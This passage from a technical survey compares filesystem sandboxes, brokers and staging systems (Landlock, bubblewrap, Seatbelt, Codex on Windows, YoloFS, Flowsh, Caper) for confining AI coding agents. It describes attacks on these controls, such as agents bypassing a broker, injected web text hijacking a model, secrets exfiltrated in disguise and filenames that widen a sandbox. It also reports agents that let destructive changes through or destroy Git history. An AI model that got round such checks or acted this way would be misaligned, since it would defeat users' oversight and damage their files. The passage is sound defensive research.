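Landlock rules can only grant access, so they can't allow `/home/ana/shop` and then exclude `.env`. Adding another layer doesn't help, since it also consists of grants. Ana's harness could grant `src`, `tests` and `build` separately, but then, as with WASI, the agent couldn't create files at the top level of the project.

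Symbolic links cause little trouble. The kernel follows the link and checks the file it reaches, so writing to `logs/today.txt` requires a grant that covers `/var/log/shop`. Landlock also blocks a sandboxed process from linking or moving a file into another directory if the file would gain access rights there, so the process can't give a protected file a new name in a writable place. Existing hard links can cause more trouble, because Landlock checks the directories on the path that the program used. A grant for the project therefore lets the program write to `notes.txt`, which also changes `/home/ana/notes.txt`.

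Landlock can't yet restrict some operations on metadata, including changes to a file's permissions or owner. It also doesn't restrict files that were opened before the restrictions took effect. On older kernels, where Landlock's interface predates version 3, a program can also empty a file that it has no right to write to.

Salaün advises developers to enforce whatever the user's kernel supports, and the example code runs without restrictions if Landlock is missing. This approach is reasonable for a program that guards against its own bugs, but it is the wrong default for a harness whose user believes that `.env` is protected. OpenAI's Codex is stricter and rejects a policy that the platform's sandbox can't enforce.

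### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap, which both Codex and Zed use on Linux, gives a process its own arrangement of mounts. For Ana's policy, Codex would build it in this order:

1. the whole filesystem, read-only;
2. `/home/ana/shop`, writable;
3. `.git` and `.env`, read-only again.

Each mount hides whatever was already under its path, so the order of mounts matters. OpenAI's *linux-sandbox* records a March 2026 change that reapplied blocked paths after the writable mounts. Codex now applies overlapping rules from least to most specific, according to OpenAI.

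Every process started inside the sandbox gets the same mounts. A symbolic link out of the project leads to a read-only file, and Linux does not let a process create a hard link from one mount to another. But as with Landlock, a process can still change a file outside the project through an existing hard link such as `notes.txt`.

Mounts need concrete paths, so Codex has to find the files that match a pattern before it can hide them. If Ana denied access to every file in the project whose name ends in `.env`, Codex would search for those files before starting the command and hide each one. If the search failed, the command wouldn't run. The search can be slow in a large project, so users can limit its depth, but then Codex doesn't hide matching files further down. Codex also can't hide a file that the command creates after the search. Ana avoids these problems because her rule names a single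 file.

OpenAI notes that some containers block kernel features that bubblewrap needs. If Codex runs in such a container without its own sandbox, Ana has to build her two exceptions into the container.

### Seatbelt

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which takes a text profile of rules. A rule can contain a pattern, so Ana's policy needs little more than one rule that allows writing in the project and another that denies `.git` and `.env`. According to Commey, the last matching rule applies. Processes inherit the profile from the program that started them.

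Seatbelt checks each access against the patterns as it happens, so a deny clause covers matching files that don't exist yet. It resolves symbolic links first but misses existing hard links. Apart from those links, it can express Ana's policy almost exactly. Its main drawback is that Apple has deprecated the interface, although Commey notes that harnesses still depend on it.

### The Codex sandbox for Windows

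Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that Windows had no ready-made equivalent. AppContainer suits apps that declare in advance what they need, which an agent can't do. Windows Sandbox is a separate virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's own files and tools. Lowering the trust level of the project directory would have opened it to every low-trust process on the machine.

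OpenAI instead built a sandbox around access control lists, which Windows attaches to files and directories to record who may do what. Codex creates an identity that belongs to no real user. It adds this identity to the project's list with permission to write, and adds entries that deny it writing in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Each command then runs with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's identity that makes Windows check every write twice:

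allowed = (the account may write) ∧ (an identity on the token's restricted list may write).

The restricted list contains the new identity, the login session and the built-in group Everyone. The agent can therefore still write to any directory that Everyone can write to, even outside the project.

In the first version, Codex ran commands under the user's own account. It now runs them under separate local accounts, mainly because Windows Firewall could not otherwise block network access for the agent's commands alone. Child processes stay within the same limits.

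These rules are stored on the real disk, so changing the policy can mean updating many files' lists, while on macOS Codex only has to generate a new profile. According to OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026), the Windows sandbox in April 2026 could make a file in a writable project read-only but not unreadable, so Codex refused to run commands under a policy that required unreadable files.

| | Landlock | Bubblewrap in Codex | Seatbelt | Codex on Windows |
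|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule is attached to | A directory or file | A mount | A path or pattern | The access list of a directory or file |
| Forbidden file in a permitted directory | No direct way to exclude it | Read-only mount over the file | Deny clause | Deny entry |
| New file that matches a denied pattern | Same access as its directory | Not hidden | Denied | Same access as its directory |
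| Existing hard link to a file outside | Writable | Writable | Writable | One list for both names |

### When enforcers disagree

A harness typically has several enforcers, such as a path check in the edit tool, an approval step for patches and a sandbox for commands. Let Aᵢ be the set of files that enforcer i permits. If every write has to pass all k enforcers, the agent can write only to

A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ.

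If each enforcer guards a different route, the agent can write to

A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ.

In the second case, losing an exception in one enforcer is enough to expose the file.

Codex had this problem in March 2026. OpenAI was introducing a new form of policy that let users block a path inside a writable directory. Parts of Codex still used the older form, so Codex translated each new policy into it. The older form couldn't represent every exception, and one of its settings, meant for sessions sandboxed by something outside Codex, couldn't represent blocked paths at all.

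In *safety* (2026), bolinfest (Bolin's username on GitHub) explains that the code that decided whether a patch needed approval consulted the translated policy. If the translation had dropped a path that the user's policy blocked, Codex could automatically approve a patch to that path. The fix, merged on 7 March, gave the approval code the new policy itself and made it reject blocked paths before considering any broader permission. It also added a test for the case that had failed.

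This was one of nine linked changes, which also converted the configuration, the Seatbelt profiles and the bubblewrap mounts. After most of that work was done, Bolin found a few approval paths that still used the older form and corrected them in a separate change. Each place in the code that reads the policy adds another chance for this mistake, just as a second patch parser does when handling patches.

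### An agent that can't open the project

Commey's system keeps one set of path rules and generates the command sandbox from it. It also confines the agent, which most harnesses leave outside the sandbox. The agent's process can load its own program, read its signing key and connect to another process through one local socket, but it can't open any file in the project.

At the other end of the socket is a broker, a trusted program that handles files, starts programs and makes network requests for the agent. Suppose the agent asks to read `sample.cfg`, Ana's link to `.env`. The broker handles the request in six stages:

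1. It verifies the signature and rejects the request if it is old or has already been used.
2. It resolves the path to `.env` and records the file's inode number.
3. It compares `.env` with the rules, which require approval for reading likely passwords and keys.
4. It holds the request and shows Ana that the agent wants to read `.env`, along with the agent's stated reason.
5. If she approves and the agent sends the request again, the broker opens the file and confirms that it has the recorded inode number.
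6. It logs the result. Each log entry is signed and includes a hash of the one before, so later changes to the log are detectable.

Programs such as Python open files themselves, so the broker can't handle their requests individually. Instead, the broker turns the path rules into a Seatbelt profile before it starts such a program. It writes the rules in reverse order because it follows the first rule that matches, while Seatbelt follows the last. Commey compared the two on 52 combinations of path and access. All the results were as specified, including three where the two were meant to differ.

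Generating a profile can introduce new mistakes. An earlier version inserted file names without escaping them, so Seatbelt could interpret part of a name as a rule, which let the agent widen the sandbox. The broker now escapes every path. Commey found eight flaws of various kinds in the system while building the tests and reviewing the code.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks on files, programs, network access, the request protocol and approvals. The tests also included 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running tests, and seven multi-step workflows.

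| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Blocked | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Broker, agent not confined | 12 | 13 | 49 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 58 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

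The fourth row shows why the agent's own process needs a sandbox. All ten attacks in which the agent bypassed the broker succeeded in that configuration, and none succeeded against the full system. The two attacks that beat the full system sent a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed. Path rules can't prevent that if the agent is allowed to read the secret.

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced publicly disclosed incidents. The allowlist with a command sandbox stopped four of them, while the full system blocked seven and held three. When Commey removed the requirement for human approval, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence.

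Commey's figures are most useful for showing how the parts contribute, because every configuration faced the same attacks. They are less reliable as a comparison with real products, partly because Commey used only one small Python project.

The strictness also blocked legitimate work, partly because the ban on creating processes, which had helped in the race trials, applied here too. The three failed workflows were creating a Python environment, running a build that starts another program, and committing all edited files in one step. A C++ or Rust project would probably be affected more than this Python project, because C++ and Rust compilers normally start other programs.

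Speed is less of a problem. A request that does nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds. About 3.6 of those were spent on authentication, mainly saving a record that prevents the agent from reusing the request. Programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with the system than without it. These delays are small compared with the seconds a model may need to produce its next tool call. But the broker handles one request at a time, so one agent's long test run delays every other agent sharing it.

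The system runs only on macOS. On Linux, Landlock could confine the agent's process, but it couldn't enforce the exceptions for programs the broker starts. Commey suggests giving those programs a view of the project that omits protected files, or adding a supervisor for decisions that depend on the current state. The tests also used scripted requests, so it is unclear how well an existing coding agent would work through the broker.

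### What restrictions cost an agent

An agent that meets a refusal may find another route, waste time or give up. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied these reactions with Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds operating-system restrictions to an existing benchmark. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 practical command-line tasks. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

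- Control: administrator rights, an open network and a writable filesystem.
- Non-root: an ordinary user account, with everything else unchanged.
- Strict: an ordinary account that can't gain further privileges, a fixed list of permitted internet domains, and a filesystem that is read-only apart from the working, temporary and cache directories.

The agents received no warning about the restrictions and discovered them only when an operation failed.

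All 12 combinations solved fewer tasks and cost more at the strict level. Grok 4.5 in its own harness had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. The harness also affected the results, as Grok 4.5's drop was 13.9 points in Codex.

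These losses partly reflect the benchmark. Seven tasks required something that the strict level forbids. Some of the benchmark's checks also rejected sound work because the agent had installed a tool in a permitted directory instead of the expected one. For the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the average results were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
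| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on each of two tasks to see where the extra cost came from, and read the 200 runs under the strict level. In almost all of them, the agent built a workaround instead of giving up, for example by compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

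The extra failures were mostly in tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on those 32 tasks fell by 15.8 points, while the other 50 showed no clear change. Before adopting a policy, an organisation could therefore run known solutions under it to estimate how much it would reduce success.

File restrictions were a minor cause of the 7.4-point loss. Switching from an administrator account to an ordinary one accounts for 5.6 of those points. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records of refused actions for 2,051 strict runs. The agent hit a network restriction in 500 of these, a privilege restriction in 283 and a file restriction in 158, with some runs counted more than once. Ana's agent already has an ordinary account and can write to nearly all of the project under her policy, so it would probably lose much less than these agents did.

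### A file that only the compiler may read

Some files have to be available to a build but not to the agent that starts it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a fluid simulation program in which a few modules contain unpublished or licensed research. The compiler has to read these modules to build the program, but the agent mustn't, because anything the agent reads leaves the machine as part of its conversation with the model.

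A sandbox that restricts paths can't distinguish these two reads, because the agent and the compiler use the same account and the compiler inherits the limits of the agent's shell. Blocking the modules makes the build fail, but allowing them lets any other program the agent starts in the same sandbox read them too. Inheritance normally prevents an agent from escaping its limits by starting another program, but here it also prevents a legitimate exception for the compiler.

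Roy classified 15 ways the contents could reach the agent in a Claude Code installation. The sandbox alone covered seven of them, the permission rules alone covered one, both covered two, and neither covered five. Roy derived most of this from documentation and saw only two attempts refused in practice, so the table describes what the rules can express more than how well they work.

Even a sandbox that could identify the compiler wouldn't be enough. On Linux, an administrator can use SELinux to give a compiler different permissions from the process that started it. But the agent still chooses how to run the compiler and reads its output. An error message quotes the faulty line, and the agent can make the compiler print much more of a file. The policy therefore has to limit the compiler's output as well as its access.

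A user without administrator rights over the kernel can partly enforce the policy with a broker. The protected modules belong to a second account, and the agent asks a service running under that account to build a particular version of its code. The service follows a build recipe that the agent can't change. If the service returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent gets little help correcting its mistakes. If it returns the error messages, they may contain lines from the modules. Roy thinks this works where the protected files are stable and separate from the code being edited.

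Writing raises the same difficulty, because Git has to write to `.git` but the agent mustn't do so directly. Commey's broker can tell the two apart because it starts every program itself and gives only Git a profile that allows such writes. It must also filter the options the agent passes to Git. When Commey removed that filter, one of the disclosed incidents succeeded again, because Git's own write permission was enough to change its settings.

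### Do users switch strict sandboxes off?

A sandbox that interrupts too much work may protect nothing, because users can usually turn it off. Unsuitable sandboxes and automatic approval recur in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Codex's fallback prompts, which offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, make this more likely. In April 2026, OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* (2026) recorded a fix for a bug that made ordinary edits fail in the sandbox and trigger this generic prompt. To get a legitimate edit through, the user had to click "yes" and let it run outside the sandbox. After several such prompts, the user has less reason to look closely at one caused by a forbidden write.

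However, removing the sandbox doesn't remove the pressure. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Wiesen writes, users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to reduce approval fatigue, since Codex can do routine work inside it without approval. How well this works depends on how closely B matches the work. Commey's system needed 8 approvals for 46 operations, a rate that could become tiresome over a full day.

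Roy had less trouble during seven weeks of research with Claude Code. The permission rules blocked 64 commands, but none of the blocks prevented ordinary work on the protected files. However, 54 of the 64 were chains of several commands in which only one broke a rule, and the harness blocked the whole chain. A sandbox would have stopped only the forbidden operation. Other users might have been less patient, since Roy designed the rules and had good reasons to keep them.

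None of this shows how often people disable a sandbox, or whether a stricter one makes them do so sooner. It does suggest that the size of the exception matters. Suppose a package manager fails because it needs to write to a cache directory C in Ana's home directory. Running it without the sandbox lets it write to any file that Ana can. Adding the directory to the sandbox gives it only

B ∪ C.

Several harnesses support such narrow exceptions. Codex lets users add a writable directory or allow a particular kind of command to run outside the sandbox. It can also send approval requests to a second agent, which refuses those that pose critical risks. This saves the user time but relies on another model's judgement. In Zed, the agent asks for specific extra access and gives a reason, but it can't ask to write to `.git`.

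Narrow exceptions still require someone to know what the command needs. A program may report only the first file it couldn't write, so Ana could grant write access to that file's directory, and the next run could fail on a file in another directory.

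## Can changes be held back until their effects are known?

A harness can run a command first and decide afterwards whether to keep its changes, as long as the command can't modify the real files in the meantime. The command gets a private view of the disk, where it can read, edit and delete files as usual. When it finishes, the harness examines what changed and either applies the changes to the real files or discards them. With this technique, called staging, the harness can check which files the command actually changed instead of predicting which ones it will change.

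### What staging gains

Let O be the set of files that the command created, changed, renamed or deleted in its private view. The real files stay as they were while it runs. If the harness then commits the changes, meaning that it applies them to the real files and writes nothing else, the actual write set W equals O. The policy therefore holds exactly when

O ⊆ A.

The halting problem no longer matters, because the command has either finished or reached its time limit. A checker with no information about the variable `OUT` had to refuse Ana's build script. With staging, the harness runs the script, finds ten new pages in `build` and accepts them. If `OUT` was empty, it finds the pages in the root directory and discards them.

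Staging also avoids the half-finished work that a run-time refusal can leave behind, because discarding the private view removes all of a script's changes.

### What discarding the changes doesn't undo

Staging can hold back only changes made inside the private view. If a command prints the keys in `.env`, the model receives them, and discarding the command's file changes doesn't take them back. Similarly, *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that a filesystem snapshot can't "un-send" an HTTP request. If an agent has rented a cloud server, undoing that requires another request to the provider.

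Restoring files can also leave running programs inconsistent with the disk. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), many agent frameworks restore only the files, so a process that started before the restore keeps its old memory and open files.

Some outgoing actions can be delayed until they have been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps file changes in a private copy, puts messages and similar actions in an outbox, and checks both together before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the system records that the message derives from the logs and can hold it back. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 of the researchers' test workflows, compared with 14 for adaptations of existing defences. The researchers designed the workflows around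 the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so a high score was likely.

Holding an action in an outbox works better for a message than for a download, because a package manager can't continue until it has the package. Reads and most network requests therefore have to be allowed or denied before they happen.

### OverlayFS

Linux's OverlayFS can provide the private view. As Brown describes in *Overlay Filesystem*, it combines a lower and an upper directory tree into a merged one. For staging, the lower tree contains Ana's real files, the upper tree starts empty, and the command works in the merged tree.

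When the command opens a real file for writing, OverlayFS copies it to the upper tree, and the command changes the copy. New files also go there. If the command deletes a real file, OverlayFS hides it from the merged view by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. The harness can find O by examining the upper tree. It should compare the copies with the originals, because OverlayFS may copy a file that the command opened for writing but never changed.

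Copying can also separate hard links. Unless the `index` option is on, an edit to `notes.txt` affects only the copy, and its hard link `/home/ana/notes.txt` keeps the old contents in the merged view. At the commit, `/home/ana/notes.txt` changes only if the harness writes to `notes.txt` in place instead of replacing it.

Zhong and colleagues give two reasons why OverlayFS is awkward for agents. Renaming a file copies all its contents, which is slow for large files. A single upper tree also combines the changes from every command, so the harness can't undo just the last one. The harness could add a new layer after each command, but lookups slow down as layers accumulate. In their tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers had become too long for the kernel.

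### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, avoids both problems by storing the contents of changed files separately from their paths. It covers the machine's whole filesystem, including files outside the project, and uses three structures:

- The file store is a directory of numbered files with the contents of everything the agent has created or changed.
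- The override tree records where each changed path now leads: to a numbered file, to a place in the real filesystem, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- The journal is a log of every change to the override tree.

Suppose the agent corrects `src/cart.py`, deletes `src/money.py` and renames the cart file to `src/basket.py`. It then renames `photos`, a directory with several gigabytes of product pictures, to `images`.

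| Operation | Change to the override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| Open `src/cart.py` for writing | `src/cart.py` → staged file 1 | Stage |
| Write the correction | None | None |
| Delete `src/money.py` | `src/money.py` → nothing | Delete |
| Rename `src/cart.py` to `src/basket.py` | `src/basket.py` → staged file 1; `src/cart.py` → nothing | Rename |
| Rename `photos` to `images` | `images` → the real `photos`; `photos` → nothing | Rename |

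The first operation copies the cart file into the store, and the second changes that copy. Neither rename copies any contents. If the agent now opens `images/mug.jpg`, YoloFS reads the real `photos/mug.jpg`.

A command-line program shows Ana the result by replaying the journal, reconstructing the override tree and comparing it with the disk. Here O contains the three paths in `src` and everything under the old and new names of the picture directory, all of which her policy permits. If she commits, the program puts staged file 1 at `src/basket.py`, removes the two old source files and renames the real picture directory. If two files have swapped names, it moves them through temporary paths so that neither overwrites the other. If she aborts, YoloFS clears all three structures. The agent can't make this choice itself, because the kernel rejects commit requests from processes working inside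 YoloFS.

### Undoing one command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal and starting a new generation of staged files. If a later command opens an earlier staged file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. Each journal record includes what its path pointed to before the change, so YoloFS can list a command's changes without replaying the whole session.

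Suppose the agent next runs `make package`, which unexpectedly deletes `src`. YoloFS shows the agent the deletions and lets it return to the snapshot from before the command. To restore that snapshot, YoloFS replays the journal records that led to it and installs the resulting override tree. It keeps the abandoned changes, so Ana can still inspect what `make package` did, and the agent can go back to them if undoing the command was a mistake. By contrast, a rollback in ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, discards all changes made after the snapshot.

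Snapshots also protect work that Git can't restore. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* notes that agents sometimes use Git commands that destroy uncommitted changes or damage the project's history. YoloFS treats Git's files like any others, so it can restore them too.

The slowdown is small. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary ext4 filesystem, except that it took 3.5 seconds longer to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

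### Asking at the moment of access

Staging can't undo reads, so YoloFS controls them with path rules. A rule can allow all access, deny it, permit only reading, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. When rules overlap, the most specific one applies. Ana could make the whole machine read-only, allow writing in the project, and make `.git` and `.env` read-only again. Landlock can't express this combination directly. To keep the agent from reading her keys, she would have to choose "ask" or "deny" for `.env` instead.

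When a program tries to open a file that needs Ana's approval, the kernel pauses the program and shows her the path, the operation and the program's name. She can answer for this access only or add a rule for later ones. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access.

The user can judge the prompt more easily than a command because it names the file being accessed. Her answer also applies to later requests for that path from any program. Once she allows access, the paused program continues, so the harness doesn't have to rerun the command with wider permissions.

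### Two evaluations of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, along with three other harnesses. One set of tests used the 11 tasks in which a routine command also destroyed files, and the other used 112 ordinary file operations.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1.45 | 2.1.45 | 0.101.0 | 0.0.411 | 0.29.0 |
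| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| 11 tasks with hidden side effects | 8 corrected by the agent, 3 still reversible | 10 failed, 1 asked the user | 11 asked the user | 10 failed, 1 asked the user | 9 failed, 2 didn't run the command |
| Success in 112 routine tasks | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| User interactions per routine task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
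| Tool calls per routine task | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The researchers did not tell the agent to look for damage. In one task, a compiled program meant to check code style deleted two source files. Claude Code couldn't read the program's source, but it found the deletions odd for a style checker and restored the snapshot. In the three tasks where it accepted the damage, the changes were still in staging, where a user could reject them.

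These results come from very small projects, the largest of which had 41 lines of code, so two deleted files stand out much more than they would among a thousand changes. The tests also didn't establish whether a person would have rejected the other three changes.

The routine tasks each involved a single operation, such as copying a file inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. An automatic driver answered every prompt with "allow", and with "don't ask again" where it could, so the figures measure interruptions, not whether the prompts prevent harm. YoloFS never prompted for files in the project and usually prompted once for a path outside it. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely but needed more tool calls, because it tried commands in its sandbox and then had to repeat some outside it. Newer versions have replaced all these harnesses and models, so the comparison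 is more useful for judging the designs than for choosing a product.

### Who should judge the observed changes?

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS on a larger set of similar tasks with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. They built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that used the same request and command. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of the dangerous tasks, a share not far below the earlier 8 of 11. Still, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without an approval step. Of the 36 tasks where the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agent was an unreliable reviewer on its own, though a user who reviewed the staged files could still have rejected those changes.

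Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, has a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether to accept each command's effects. Caper runs the command in a container without network access and withholds the output from the agent. It then sends the second model a short report of changed files, reads of passwords or keys, and attempted connections. If that model refuses, Caper restores the container and tells the agent why.

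To find out what the report contributed, they also gave the same approver no information about effects, or effects that it had predicted from the command and the files it referred to:

| Information about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only observation let nearly all the harmless commands through. Staging therefore helped here mostly by blocking fewer harmless commands.

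An accurate report doesn't make up for a poor reviewer. When a weaker approver was shown the observed effects, the share of blocked twins fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The choice of reviewer may also partly explain why Caper did better than YoloFS, since GPT-5.6 Luna judged the changes under Caper, while the agent's own model judged them under YoloFS.

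Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS on SABER, a benchmark that includes leaked secrets as well as damaged files. Harm occurred in 21.2% of the tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% without any approval step. They attribute this result to credentials that the agent had already sent. Staging gave no measurable protection overall on these tasks, though the difference is too small to show that YoloFS increased harm.

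Caper's report describes only one run. A malicious script can run harmlessly while it is being observed and do damage later, so a harmless run is no reason to trust the script next time, even if its files were committed. The same applies to any accepted file that another program will run.

### Flowsh

Kim, Trampert and colleagues describe Flowsh, a shell for agents, in *FLOWSH* (November 2026). Flowsh automatically decides about many staged changes based on both which files a command changed and where the command's information came from.

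Each file and network address has a label with two parts: whether its data is trusted, and who may read it. Flowsh combines the labels of the agent's conversation, every file that the command opens for reading and every server it contacts. A single untrusted source makes the whole command untrusted. The policy sets a limit for each path, and after the command ends, Flowsh requires

ℓ(c) ⊑ m(p) for every p in O,

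where ℓ(c) is the combined label of command c, m(p) is the limit for path p, and ⊑ means "at least as trusted as, and no more confidential than".

Suppose Ana's agent reads an untrusted web page, then runs a script that corrects `src/cart.py` and adds a task to `.vscode/tasks.json`. Flowsh's policy could allow untrusted commands to change source code but not editor tasks. Under that policy, Flowsh would hold back both changes and show Ana that the task file broke the policy. If the agent had used only trusted information, Flowsh would have committed both changes without asking, a distinction that an ordinary path rule can't make.

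If Ana refuses, Flowsh also discards the correction to the cart. Kim and colleagues chose this because a command's changes may depend on one another. For example, a command might rename a file and update its path in a protected settings file. If Flowsh kept only the rename, the settings would refer to a file that no longer exists. Ana can still ask the agent for a new command that makes only the permitted change.

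Flowsh can't stage network requests, so a proxy checks each one before sending it. If the proxy blocks a request, the agent can ask for approval and try again in a later command.

Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 three times each, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the model. They tested one setting in which a simulated approver answered every request correctly and another in which nobody gave any approvals. The "lax" sandbox allowed everything, while the "standard" one resembled Claude Code's settings.

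| | Lax sandbox | Standard sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with approver | 96.1% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approver | 77.5% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approvals | 94.1% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approvals | 77.9% | 64.8% | 61.8% |
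| Successful attacks, no approvals | 51 of 51 | 3 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

The attack result is strong because the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output as soon as injected text reached it. But the attacks only tried to overwrite a file that later runs code or to send confidential data to the attacker.

In the setting with an approver, Flowsh needed far fewer approvals than the two sandboxes, but both sandboxes asked before every shell command, even one that only read a file. Real harnesses may ask less often, so the reduction may be smaller in practice. The researchers also chose suitable labels for the files in each task, which Ana would have to do herself.

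Flowsh sometimes treats a command as having used information that it didn't use. It counts every file opened for reading as read, and it ignores the order of events, so an untrusted file that a script opens last affects the label of everything the script wrote earlier. It also ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, which caused 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver. A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

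Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Flowsh's information helps people make better decisions. Users could easily start approving the final review out of habit. According to Anthropic figures they cite, users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A harness can reduce how much Ana has to read by checking O ⊆ A automatically and discarding violations. She then has to judge only whether the permitted changes are right.

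### If the real files change before the commit

Ana may keep working while the agent's changes are in staging. If she fixes a spelling mistake in the real `src/cart.py` after the agent has staged a new version, a commit that simply installs the staged version erases her correction. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts between sessions to other tools. With OverlayFS, even saving the real file is a problem. Brown writes that changes to the lower tree while it is in use are "not allowed" and have undefined results. Flowsh reduces the risk by mounting OverlayFS anew for each command instead of once for a whole session.

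Cordon records its staged changes and their targets before a commit. According to Chen and colleagues, if a crash interrupts the commit, the system completes it only if the staged files and targets are still consistent with this record. A harness could make a similar check before every commit. It would save a hash h of each original file when the command first changes it, at time t₁, and commit at time t₂ only if

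h(p, t₁) = h(p, t₂) for every p in O.

If Ana has edited the cart, the hashes differ, and the harness can show her both versions. The commit writes to the real disk, so it needs the same protection against check-to-use races that an edit tool does.

Comparing only the files in O still misses some conflicts. The agent's cart may import `to_cents` from `src/rounding.py`, but Ana has meanwhile renamed that function in the real file. The cart's hash hasn't changed, so the commit goes ahead and the shop stops working. To catch this, the harness would also have to compare the files the agent read, or rerun the tests on a copy that combines the staged changes with Ana's current files.
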